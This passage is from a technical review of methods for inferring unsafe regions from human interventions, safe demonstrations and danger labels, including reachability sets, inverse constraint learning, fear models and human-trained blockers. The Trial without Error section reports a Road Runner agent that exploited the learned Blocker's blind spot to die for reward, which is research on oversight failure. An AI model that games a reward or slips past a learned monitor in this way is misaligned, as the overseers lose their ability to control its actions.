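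| Learned | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The drop from the standard set to the learned set was statistically significant (p = 0.0328), as was the larger drop from the standard set to the conservative set (p < 0.01), but the difference between the learned and conservative sets was not. Trust ratings did not improve significantly with the learned set (p = 0.21). Participants also showed no preference for it over the conservative set (p = 0.8), although it gave nine of the 11 shorter detours.

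### What the study can support

The predictions came close, which suggests that where people step in during one task helps predict where they will in another. *MILE* (2025) provides similar evidence from a real robot. People took over from the robot 30–40% of the time, and a model of when and how people intervene predicted these takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted no intervention. Predicting a person's interventions isn't the same as locating danger, though, because a robot that avoids a harmless area that makes its supervisor nervous will also be interrupted less.

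McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted set did not contain the entire true backward reachable set. This made sense for an experiment on interruptions, because a car that followed an overconfident person's set would turn too late. But it also removed the people whose labels miss danger, so the study cannot show that people are reliably conservative. The 43 late interventions still came from participants who passed this check.

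The conservative team's results also weaken the case for the method. Doubling the obstacle reduced false positives at least as much as the fitted set did, and it requires no supervisor data, library or fitting. A fitted set may still be worthwhile where space is tight and detours are more of a problem than they were in this game. Classifiers trained on blocked actions don't assume that people do anything like a reachability calculation, but they also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

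### Pressing the button for other reasons

People often stop robots that pose no danger. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a 1.18 m humanoid walk straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s and asked them to stop it at the closest distance that still felt comfortable. The robot came to rest an average of 62–66 cm away with its arms down and about 98 cm away with them stretched forward, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. Because these distances already include the robot's stopping movement, all the free space left between it and the person was margin.

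The margin did not closely match the robot's shape. Stretching the arms brought the hands 45 cm nearer, but the average stopping distance grew by only 31–36 cm, so people typically left less room in front of the hands than they had in front of the body. The distance that would satisfy 80% of people grew by 59 cm, from 0.88 m to 1.47 m. When asked what had influenced them, 35 of the 41 people chose the robot's speed, which never varied, and 29 chose the sound of its approach. Gao and colleagues present their boundaries as a model of when people intervene and keep collision safety as a separate constraint.

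Supervisors with a job to get done also step in for reasons other than danger. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress, and one experienced operator took over because the robot was navigating inefficiently. A fitting procedure that treated these interventions as signs of danger would place the safe set's boundary where robots tend to get stuck or navigate inefficiently.

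Pooling data from different people is also a problem, because an average of several groups' boundaries may not match any one person's. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that ratings of a robot's safety fell into distinct groups and depended on the person's role. Participants who interacted with the robot at close range agreed with each other more than the others did, and repeated exposure did not shift the average rating.

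Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking people to intervene at the last moment when the system could still escape. In simulated emergency braking with that instruction, novices brake too early at low speeds, and practice reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining error comes from how people perceive the situation or understand its physics.

### Judging when something will arrive

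To press at the last safe moment, a person has to estimate how long is left before contact. In *Audiovisual estimation of Time-to-contact*, Leblond, Baurès and colleagues (2026) showed 20 students a ball approaching along a corridor on a screen. The ball disappeared after two seconds and would have reached them 0.75 to 3 seconds later. The students pressed a key when they thought it would arrive. On average, they pressed 191 milliseconds too early when the ball moved at constant speed and 270 milliseconds too late when it accelerated at 7 m/s². Adding sound changed these averages to 252 milliseconds early and 210 milliseconds late. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 5.4 m in 270 milliseconds.

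The late presses fit a long-standing finding that people largely ignore acceleration and extrapolate from the speed they last saw. Practice seems to do little to correct this. Leblond and colleagues told participants the size of their error after every trial, but the bias persisted, and another study is titled *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*. A supervisor is therefore most likely to miss danger when a vehicle is speeding up.

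The length of the wait also affects when people step in. In *Vasopressin and angiotensin II pathways differentially modulate human fear response dynamics*, judged time grew roughly as the square root of actual time (average exponent 0.495), so doubling the actual time raised the judged time by only about 41%. *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli* also found that people underestimated the time left when arrival was 3.5 to 5 seconds away. Underestimating the time left makes people step in early, which produces false alarms. At short times, many experiments find that people overestimate the time left, which makes them step in late.

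Researchers disagree about where one error changes to the other. In some results the crossover is near one second, while in others it moves with the average of the times shown in the session. If the second account is right, the same clip could get an early label in one session and a late label in another, depending on the other clips shown.

Observers also expect large objects to arrive sooner than they do and small ones later, according to *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors* (Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels, 2023). *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation* (DeLucia, Oberfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains that people judge partly by how large an object looks, so a big distant object can seem more urgent than a small near one that will arrive first. Labels from such observers would give a lorry a wider unsafe region than a motorcycle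 with the same speed and brakes.

### Judging speed and brakes

Even perfect timing would not locate the boundary, because whether two seconds is enough to stop depends on the speed and the brakes. A car at distance d and speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop exactly at the wall. Fajen, who studies how people control braking, describes a skilled driver as comparing this figure with the maximum deceleration the brakes can deliver. A ratio of 1.0 separates situations where the driver can still stop from those where it is too late, so it marks the same boundary as V = 0. Drivers can see the required deceleration from the way the scene expands and flows past, but they have to learn the strength of the brakes because they can't see it.

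Drivers learn their car's braking limits imperfectly. In *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection*, three groups practised in simulated cars with weak, strong or unlimited brakes until their success rates were similar. When they had to choose between stopping and crossing ahead of another car, they collided in 24.6%, 14.0% and 8.2% of cases respectively. Part of the difference could arise even if every driver knew the brakes perfectly, because weak brakes leave less chance to correct a bad decision. But a group that had fully allowed for its weaker brakes would have started braking sooner, which would have partly made up for this.

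People also misjudge speed. Participants in *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective* overestimated low speeds and underestimated high ones, and were most accurate between 25 and 35 mph. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a driver who judges speed 10% too low underestimates stopping distance by 19%. Like a fixed two-second rule, these errors lead to false alarms at low speeds and missed danger at high speeds.

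People also misjudge what braking achieves when they are told the speeds. Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments*, asked 88 people at the University of California, Berkeley, to imagine a car that brakes from 18 mph and stops just short of a line. A second car starts from the same place at 31 mph, with the same one-second reaction time. Asked how fast the second car would be going when it crossed the line, people answered 15.5 mph on average. The correct answer is 31 mph, because the car reaches the line before the driver has begun to brake. The average answer was too low in all eight versions of the problem, by 11 to 36 mph.

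The answers also depended on whether the car crossed a line or killed a child, and on whether the participant or somebody else was driving, though neither affects the physics. *Different heuristics and same bias* (Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson, 2018) again used overestimated braking capacity as one of its standard examples of biased driving judgement. According to Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed*, giving people information about braking distances did not make their judgements less optimistic. These experiments measured judged impact speed rather than where someone would draw a boundary. Still, a person who believes hard braking removes most of the excess speed will probably widen the labelled margin too little as speed rises, even on a dry road, let alone on one whose slipperiness they have to guess.

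Supervisors of robot arms face a similar problem, because they have to know how far the arm can reach. In *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021), people who estimated a robot's reach more accurately also worked with it somewhat better (correlation 0.20). But their ratings of how well they knew its reach correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.11), so asking supervisors how well they know a robot is a poor way to choose whose labels to trust.

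### Control limits fitted to traffic

The way people drive is evidence of their safe sets, even if they never press a button to signal danger. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) assumes that safe and reasonable drivers never enter a state from which they could not avoid a collision. Their recorded driving should then stay inside a safe set, and their choices near its edge should show what they consider acceptable.

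The method infers the unsafe region from a rule, fitted to the data, for how quickly a driver lets a gap close. The rule takes the form of a control barrier function. In the simplest case, a car approaches a wall and its speed v may not exceed p·d, where d is the distance to the wall. If a driver is seen doing 20 m/s at 40 m, p must be at least 0.5 per second. The method chooses parameters that make the rule as tight as possible while still allowing nearly all the recorded behaviour, since a large enough p would permit anything. The full rule applies to pairs of cars and also limits steering and acceleration.

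Leung and colleagues then put this rule into the Hamilton-Jacobi computation. The standard version lets the other car do anything physically possible, including swerving into its neighbour, so it marks cars driving side by side in adjacent lanes as unsafe. The fitted version limits the other car to the worst behaviour that obeys the rule. Its unsafe set is much narrower in places because it assumes that nearby drivers will mostly keep to their lanes.

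Over a two-second horizon, the worst-case set filled 10.92% of the states on the grid. The fitted set included 9.62 percentage points of these, left out 1.30 and added 0.15 from outside the worst-case set. A simpler model, in which both cars brake at full force in a straight line, left out a similar amount (1.52) but added 2.52. The states that the fitted set left out are recoverable if the other drivers obey the fitted rule, but if one of them swerves, some are not, and the fitted set has missed danger.

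Leung and colleagues tested the models on recordings from a Los Angeles motorway that contained no collisions, so every state should have been rated safe. The worst-case set and the fitted one both marked at least one harmless moment as unsafe. Their lowest values were −0.38 and −0.37, so learning from drivers barely changed the result for the states rated most dangerous. The hard-braking model never went below 0.13, but Leung and colleagues regard it as too optimistic. Because the data contained no collisions, the test could not detect whether a model missed real dangers.

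The starting assumption is also open to doubt. A tailgater who gets home without crashing has spent the journey in states where a sudden stop ahead would have caused a collision, and the fit would count them all as safe. A driver who hangs back out of politeness would make the estimated safe set too small. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, had already argued that recorded trajectories alone may not answer such counterfactual questions. They proposed asking people directly how safe a scene is, whether a manoeuvre was acceptable and what the driver should have done instead.

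## Unsafe sets inferred from safe demonstrations

Even when nobody labels danger, it may be possible to infer it from the states that never appear in recordings of safe behaviour. If hundreds of recorded drivers approach a wall and none travelling at 20 m/s comes within 40 m of it, an observer may suspect that being closer at that speed is forbidden. Inverse constraint learning algorithms infer which states demonstrators were avoiding from their safe demonstrations and a reward function that describes what they wanted to achieve.

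The method suits hazards that are hard to define. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. The paper proves that the method recovers the backward reachable set under ideal conditions, which human demonstrators rarely meet.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

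A gap in the recordings is weak evidence of danger, since a commuter has no reason to visit most streets. The evidence is stronger where going there would have earned more reward. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) build on this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which treats inferring the constraint as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy that earns as much reward as the current constraint allows. The other chooses the constraint that penalises those policies most heavily compared with the demonstrations.

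Qadri and colleagues use a version with K tasks that share one constraint, such as driving between different places around the same trees. In round n, the policy player solves this problem for each task k:

πₖ,ₙ = argmax over π of J(π, rₖ), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ.

The constraint player then solves

ĉ = argmax over c of (1/K) · average over rounds i of Σₖ [ J(πₖ,ᵢ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ].

J(π, f) is the expected total of f along a trajectory that follows policy π. The reward for task k is rₖ, the demonstrator's policy is πₖᴱ, and δ is the amount of violation allowed.

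Suppose people crossing a hall always walk around a pit that is not in the algorithm's input. In the first round there is no constraint, so the policy player takes the short route over the pit. The constraint player marks the states on that route that no person visited. In the next round the policy player shifts sideways and crosses another part of the pit, and the constraint player marks that too. The game settles when the policy player's routes no longer differ from the people's in any way that a constraint could penalise. In practice, the constraint player trains a classifier to distinguish the states the policy player visited from those people visited, and the policy player has to train a new reinforcement-learning policy for every task in every round.

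### Why demonstrations cannot isolate the failure set

Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma showing that this game does not, in general, find the failure set F, such as the pit or the trees in the off-road example. Let B be the backward reachable set of F. A policy that never enters F never enters B either, because every path from B leads to F. A policy that never enters B also stays out of F, because B contains F. The rules "avoid F" and "avoid B" therefore allow exactly the same policies, so the most rewarding policies are also the same under both.

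For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, "never hit the wall" and "never be closer than v²/10 metres" allow the same drives. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues had already used this fact to generate demonstrations in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021). Their controller stepped in at the edge of the backward reachable set, and they noted that this removed no feasible trajectory.

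The same argument applies to every set that contains F and lies within B. The rule "never be closer than v²/20 metres" permits the same drives, although it corresponds to no physical boundary. Safe demonstrations can't distinguish between these sets, so which one is inferred depends on the algorithm.

### From visit densities to the larger set

The theorem shows that one exact step of the game identifies B itself. It assumes that the demonstrator and the learner both maximise reward plus causal entropy, a measure of how random their actions are. Such an agent prefers rewarding actions but gives some probability to every action the constraint allows.

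The proof compares how often the two agents visit each state. Write ρ_L(s) for the learner's density of visits to state s before there is any constraint, and ρ_E(s) for the demonstrator's. The classifier that best separates the two groups of states gives each state the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ).

A state that the learner and demonstrator visit equally often scores 0, and one that the learner visits ten times as often scores about 2.3. The learner has no constraint and acts partly at random, so ρ_L is positive everywhere. The demonstrator never enters F and therefore, by the lemma, never enters B, so ρ_E is zero throughout B and the score there is infinite. Outside B, the demonstrator's randomness makes ρ_E positive, so the score is finite, and B is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

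This step relies on the demonstrator visiting every recoverable state. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee and suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks, so that a state counts as visited if a demonstration of any task passes through it.

Randomness alone does not ensure full coverage, because the starting points matter too. For example, suppose a car that can only drive forwards is just past a pillar and heading away from it. This state is safe, but a safe demonstration can include it only by starting there, since a moment earlier the car would have been inside the pillar. The unconstrained learner reaches the state by driving through the pillar. Unless some demonstration starts there, the classifier gives the state an infinite score and wrongly flags it as unsafe.

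### The experiment with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result in simulation on a car similar to the Dubins car, whose state is its position and heading. The car has a nominal forward speed of 0.6 and must reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The controller can change the speed and set the turning rate. Both inputs are limited to 1.5 in either direction for an agile car and 0.7 for a less agile one. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

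With these numbers, the cars have very different backward reachable sets. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the worst diagonal push of about 0.85, so when it faces the obstacle it can back away under any disturbance. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. If it faces the obstacle at close range, a strong push carries it into the obstacle before it can turn around. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly used agile systems, for which the backward reachable set is almost the same as the failure set. This gave the impression that the method always finds the failure set.

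Qadri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies as the demonstrators, giving them full knowledge of the obstacle and a bonus for randomness. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals. For comparison, they used a standard solver to compute the true backward reachable set on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

The inferred sets looked similar to the computed ones, and both were larger for the less agile car. The comparison depended on a threshold, however, because the network's scores run from −1 to 1 and never reach infinity. Qadri and colleagues counted states scoring above 0.6 as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025), which uses inferred constraints to train barrier functions, sets the threshold at 0.6 for two of its simulated systems,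 0.4 for a Dubins car and 0.3 for a pendulum. Changing the threshold directly moves the boundary of the unsafe set, and the theorem does not specify what value to use.

The numerical scores are harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for each car, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. They present these scores as evidence that the method recovers the backward reachable set, but the figure's caption describes a comparison with the true failure set, which is the obstacle alone. The first version of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, which used about 150 demonstrations, has the same caption.

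The choice of reference set changes what a high score means. Precision is the share of flagged states that belong to the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the method flags. Suppose the backward reachable set is twice the size of the obstacle. If the obstacle is the reference, a perfect copy of the backward reachable set would have 100% recall but only 50% precision, while a network that had learned only the obstacle would score 100% on both. High precision for the less agile car would therefore count against the theorem if the caption is accurate, but the scores support the theorem if the caption is a mistake. Until that is settled, the visual comparison is the clearer evidence from this experiment.

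### States that nobody happened to visit

Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to sparse coverage of parts of the state space. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each one required training a full policy. The grid has 8 million points, each representing a small cell. If every demonstration passed through 1,000 cells that no other demonstration reached, all 200 would cover 2.5% of the grid. The network classifies the rest by generalizing from nearby states.

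With finite data, a state can be missing from the recordings because it is forbidden or because nobody happened to go there. Stocking and colleagues show how to weigh the two explanations. Let p be the probability, before seeing any data, that a region is forbidden. Let Φ be the probability that a demonstrator who was free to enter the region would do so during one demonstration. If N independent demonstrations all stay out, Bayes' rule gives

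P(forbidden) = p / ( p + (1 − Φ)ᴺ (1 − p) ).

The published formula has a minus sign where it should have a plus, which would produce probabilities above one. The table applies the corrected version to 200 demonstrations with p = 10%.

| Chance of entering the region if allowed (Φ) | Probability that it is forbidden after 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 23% |
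| 0.1% | 12% |

If an unconstrained demonstrator would enter a region only once in a thousand runs, 200 demonstrations that avoid it barely change the initial 10% probability that it is unsafe. A classifier that treats every unvisited state as unsafe would still flag the region.

The formula assumes that there is at most one constraint and that the algorithm has already identified the most likely candidate. It also takes Φ from a model of what the demonstrator wants, so a wrong reward function gives a wrong probability. When the model is good, few demonstrations may be enough. Stocking and colleagues divided a simulated pendulum's angles and speeds into 100 cells and forbade one of them. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden cell was usually among the five their method ranked most likely. The candidates were all single cells, so the method could not have returned the whole backward reachable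 set. Here the list of candidates determines which of the indistinguishable sets the algorithm reports.

### Habit and luck

Human demonstrators also deliberately avoid recoverable states. Yang and Sibai note that if an expert departs from the assumed reference behaviour while still in the safe set, the algorithm can infer that the states the expert avoided are part of the constraint. The inferred unsafe set is then too large.

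The inferred unsafe set can be too large. In the braking car example, if the driver never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² and the recordings cover every state from which braking that gently is enough to stop in time, the inferred boundary lies at v²/5 metres instead of v²/10. Between 0 and 20 m/s, the car could still stop in time from half of the area flagged as unsafe in the distance-speed plane.

Adding comfort to the reward function could in principle fix this. A learner that has to avoid the wall and is also penalized for hard braking will slow down early for the same reason as the driver, which leaves no difference in their behavior to attribute to a constraint. But inverse constraint learning takes the reward as given, so someone would already have to know how much the driver dislikes hard braking.

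The trained policies in Qadri and colleagues' experiment had no such habits, and their training rewarded varied behaviour. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics under favourable conditions and does not show how much human habits would widen the inferred set.

Demonstrations can also make the inferred set too small. By the lemma, any path from B leads to failure, but with a disturbance this is true only in the worst case. In the example where the road's unknown slope moves the braking car's boundary to 50 m at 20 m/s, a driver who starts braking at 45 m will stop in time on every recorded trip if the slopes are gentle. The recordings then mark 45 m as safe, although the car would hit the wall on the steepest slope. At best, demonstrations reveal the backward reachable set for the conditions that the demonstrators met or deliberately guarded against.

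Short recordings have a similar effect. If each one ends when the car passes a gate 10 m from the wall, the algorithm counts a pass at 20 m/s as a successful demonstration, even though the car will crash half a second later. The recordings have to continue until the danger has passed, just as a reachability computation needs a long enough horizon.

### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

Good drivers spend little time near the boundary of the unsafe set, where a learner most needs examples of their driving. *SAFE-GIL*, by Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), deals with this by disturbing the system while the expert controls it. It is meant to improve behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the expert's actions, but the same lack of data near the boundary affects constraint inference.

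The procedure first computes a safety value function and uses it to find the push that would move the system most quickly towards failure. At each moment during the demonstration, it draws a random limit on the strength of the push, adds the worst push within that limit to the expert's command, and applies the sum to the robot. The training data record the expert's command without the push, so the network is trained on dangerous states paired with the expert's corrections.

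A simulated wheeled robot moving among obstacles collided less often when its policy was trained on data collected with stronger pushes. The collision rate was 19% when pushes could reach 0.2, 11% at 0.4 and 7% at 0.6, and the robot's maximum turning rate was 1 rad/s. The trajectory cost of the safe trips rose by about 6% from the weakest to the strongest setting. Random noise did not improve safety, so the benefit depended on aiming the pushes at the obstacles.

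Ciftci and colleagues also had a person fly a small quadrotor with a game controller. They collected five demonstrations on two obstacle layouts, then flew each trained policy five times on each of four layouts, two of them new. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of its 20 flights, while the one trained on disturbed demonstrations never crashed. The second policy's true crash rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, but the difference between the two policies is too large to be explained by chance.

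Pushing also helps constraint inference by overriding habit. If a cautious driver who normally starts braking at 80 m is pushed to 60 m at 20 m/s, they have to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time. The recording shows that this state is recoverable because it contains a recovery the driver would never have demonstrated voluntarily.

SAFE-GIL requires the failure set and at least an approximate model of the dynamics before it can aim the pushes, and anyone who has both could compute the backward reachable set directly. Ciftci and colleagues suggest learning the definition of failure from data and point to Kim and colleagues' method as a way to do it. One might alternate between the two methods, using a rough inferred set to aim gentle pushes and the new recordings to refine the set. However, an error in the rough set would misdirect the pushes, and strong pushes can lead to states from which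 the expert fails to recover. In Ciftci and colleagues' experiments, pushes of 20–30% of the control range gave the best balance between safety and performance.

### Asking what the demonstrator passed up

An older approach, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), avoids treating every unvisited state as unsafe. It assumes that the demonstrator's cost function, the dynamics and the control limits are known. If an optimal demonstrator took a route that cost more than another one the system could have followed, the lower-cost route must violate an unknown constraint somewhere.

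Their algorithm generates such cheaper trajectories by random sampling and divides the space of possible constraints into cells. It then looks for a labelling of the cells that satisfies two conditions:

- Every cell on a demonstrated trajectory is safe.
- Every cheaper trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.

Suppose a robot detours around the middle of a corridor, and the direct route crosses cells 1, 2 and 3. If the demonstrations pass through cells 1 and 3, then cell 2 must be unsafe. If no demonstration visits cell 3 either, at least one of cells 2 and 3 is unsafe, but the data don't show which. A cell that no shorter route crosses stays undetermined however long it goes unvisited. This is more sensible than flagging everything outside the recordings, which would mark the streets a commuter never uses as unsafe.

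If the assumptions hold, the cells that are unsafe under every possible labelling are guaranteed to be a subset of the true constraint. Using only these cells as the unsafe set would miss some dangerous states, because it leaves out the undetermined cells and the states where a collision hasn't happened yet but can't be avoided. Treating every cell that isn't provably safe as unsafe would bring back the false alarms.

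Chou and colleagues also let the designer choose which features the constraint depends on, and this can separate the failure set from the backward reachable set. If the constraint may depend on position and speed, a fast car that hits the wall passes through many combinations of the two that no demonstration visited, and any of them could be the forbidden one. If the constraint may depend only on position, slow demonstrations that reach the wall show that every position in front of it is safe, so only the wall can explain why nobody drove further. A reachability computation can then add the correct margin for each speed, using the dynamics that the method already requires. But the designer has to know in advance that the definition of failure doesn't depend on speed.

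We can drop the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, but the evidence becomes weaker. If the demonstrator may take up to 20% longer than the fastest safe route, then a 12-second route shows only that routes shorter than 10 seconds are unsafe. An 11-second route might be safe, and the person might not have noticed it. The less efficient people are, the larger a detour has to be before we can infer danger from it.

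Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend this reasoning to systems with unknown dynamics. They point out that methods based on reinforcement learning usually explore as they learn and may violate the constraint while exploring. An existing method that learns only from recordings still needs some from policies that may have violated the constraint. Their own method uses only safe demonstrations. It fits a dynamics model to them, then uses the model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour.

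The method also uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a constrained optimum. If the dynamics permitted a small change that would have increased the reward, and the demonstrator did not make it, a constraint must have blocked it at that point. A demonstration that runs along a boundary therefore provides information about where the boundary lies, as well as showing that the states it visits are safe.

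In simulated robot-control tasks, Zhang and colleagues recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that learn from recordings, and the resulting policies were safer. The quality of the dynamics model limits the method, and they analyse how the model's errors affect the inferred constraint. Cautious demonstrations are a particular problem for such a model. If a driver never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the recordings don't show what full braking does, so the model has to extrapolate to estimate the distance at which a crash becomes unavoidable.

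## Classifiers trained directly on danger labels

Inferring danger from safe behaviour requires some idea of what the demonstrators wanted. If somebody labels the unsafe states instead, an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise them without a reward function or a model of the dynamics. But the classifier classifies a state by its resemblance to labelled examples, without calculating where the state leads, so any look-ahead has to come from the labels. If it is trained only on crash states, it learns the failure set, and in the braking car example it would raise the alarm only when the car hit the wall.

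### Counting back from a crash

The simplest way to add look-ahead is to label the states shortly before a crash as dangerous. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) do this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* for agents that learn games by trial and error, using a method they first proposed in 2016. Without it, their agents kept repeating fatal mistakes because an agent's network trains on recent experience. Once the agent has avoided a cliff for long enough, that experience no longer contains any falls, and further training overwrites what the network learned about the cliff.

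The remedy is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a run ends in catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last k states as "danger" and the earlier ones as "safe", where k is a fixed number called the fear radius. It keeps the danger states permanently and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each kind. It then subtracts λ·F(s) from the agent's reward for entering a state s, where F is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ scales the penalty. Nobody has to judge which states are dangerous, because the program only needs to detect a catastrophe after it happens.

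The choice of radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept dropping the pole. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero output for exactly the five moves before the catastrophe. All five states were inside the backward reachable set, so the agent was penalized only when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20 steps. Five steps had been enough in a simpler game, where a player walks along a hill with a drop at each end and can turn back at any point. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying in that game within 14 runs.

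A fixed number of steps is a fixed length of time. If the car in the braking example always hits the wall at constant speed, a radius of two seconds therefore gives the same boundary as the two-second rule, which is correct only at 20 m/s. The labels are worse if the driver tries to stop, because hard braking lengthens the time between the crash becoming unavoidable and the impact, and the labels miss more of it. A car that brakes fully from 35 m at 20 m/s hits the wall 2.6 seconds later. Two seconds before impact it was 24 m away, so the algorithm labels its states between 40 m and 24 m as safe, although the crash was already unavoidable.

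The method can also raise false alarms. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe *can* be reached in a few steps, even if the agent could still avoid it. In practice, the method stores states that preceded the agent's crashes during training, and early in training the agent crashes from many states that are recoverable.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much such false alarms can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. In the hill game λ was 40, so the limit is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time there. A car that has to park beside the wall would spend far more of its time in the danger zone.

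The fear model's output also isn't the probability of a crash, because half of its training examples are danger states. An output of 0.5 means a 50% chance that a state is a danger state only if half of all states are. If one state in a hundred is a danger state, the same output means a 1% chance.

In three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with a fear model scored higher than agents without one. In Seaquest, one of the three, they still died about as often as agents without one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been trading lives for points, which is possible when the points outweigh the penalty.

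### Blocking the action

A person who can veto actions doesn't have to rely on the agent's response to a penalty. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human overseer watch an agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replace any catastrophic action with a safe one. Saunders and Sastry were the overseers. The program recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold to block actions even on weak evidence, so that it wouldn't let catastrophes through.

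They chose catastrophes that were "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent could still escape by changing course just before the harm. In Pong, for example, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the paddle could always move up at the last moment. The backward reachable set of such a catastrophe is barely larger than the failure set, as it was for the agile car in Qadri and colleagues' experiment, so the overseer only has to recognise that harm is imminent. Losing a point is different. The decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, so an overseer trying to prevent the loss would have to block a move that looked harmless.

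Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Space Invaders, a catastrophe meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in more varied ways. Deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

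An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent scores more easily than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others in the training data, and the Blocker did not block it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

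Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But an agent that gains reward from the Blocker's errors will keep finding them. Accuracy on a held-out part of the overseer's data can't reveal this problem, because those frames were collected before the agent learned to exploit the errors.

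The Blocker also had to stay in place permanently. When Saunders and colleagues penalised Pong agents for catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. Even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices.

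### The price of a label

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the overseer's time:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person watches for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, for a total of a little over 4 hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. At that ratio, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

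Danger labels take more human effort to collect as the system becomes safer. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* applies the second idea by asking the evaluator only about novel trajectories and stopping once they are no longer novel. *TraCeS* instead uses a single safe-or-unsafe label for a whole run and trains a model to estimate how much each decision contributed to that label. This is less work for the person, but the model has to infer when the danger began, which an overseer pressing a stop button would have shown directly.

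### Calibrating a region around stopped runs

A classifier that needs very few unsafe examples also saves labour. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show a person runs of one robot policy and ask them to stop any that become unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. The method flags a new state if it is within a distance r of any error state, so the suspected unsafe region is a union of balls of radius r.

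Conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds, supplies the radius:

1. For each of the N error states, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a target miss rate ε, set r to the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

With 25 unsafe runs and a target of 20%, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21, so r is the 21st smallest distance.

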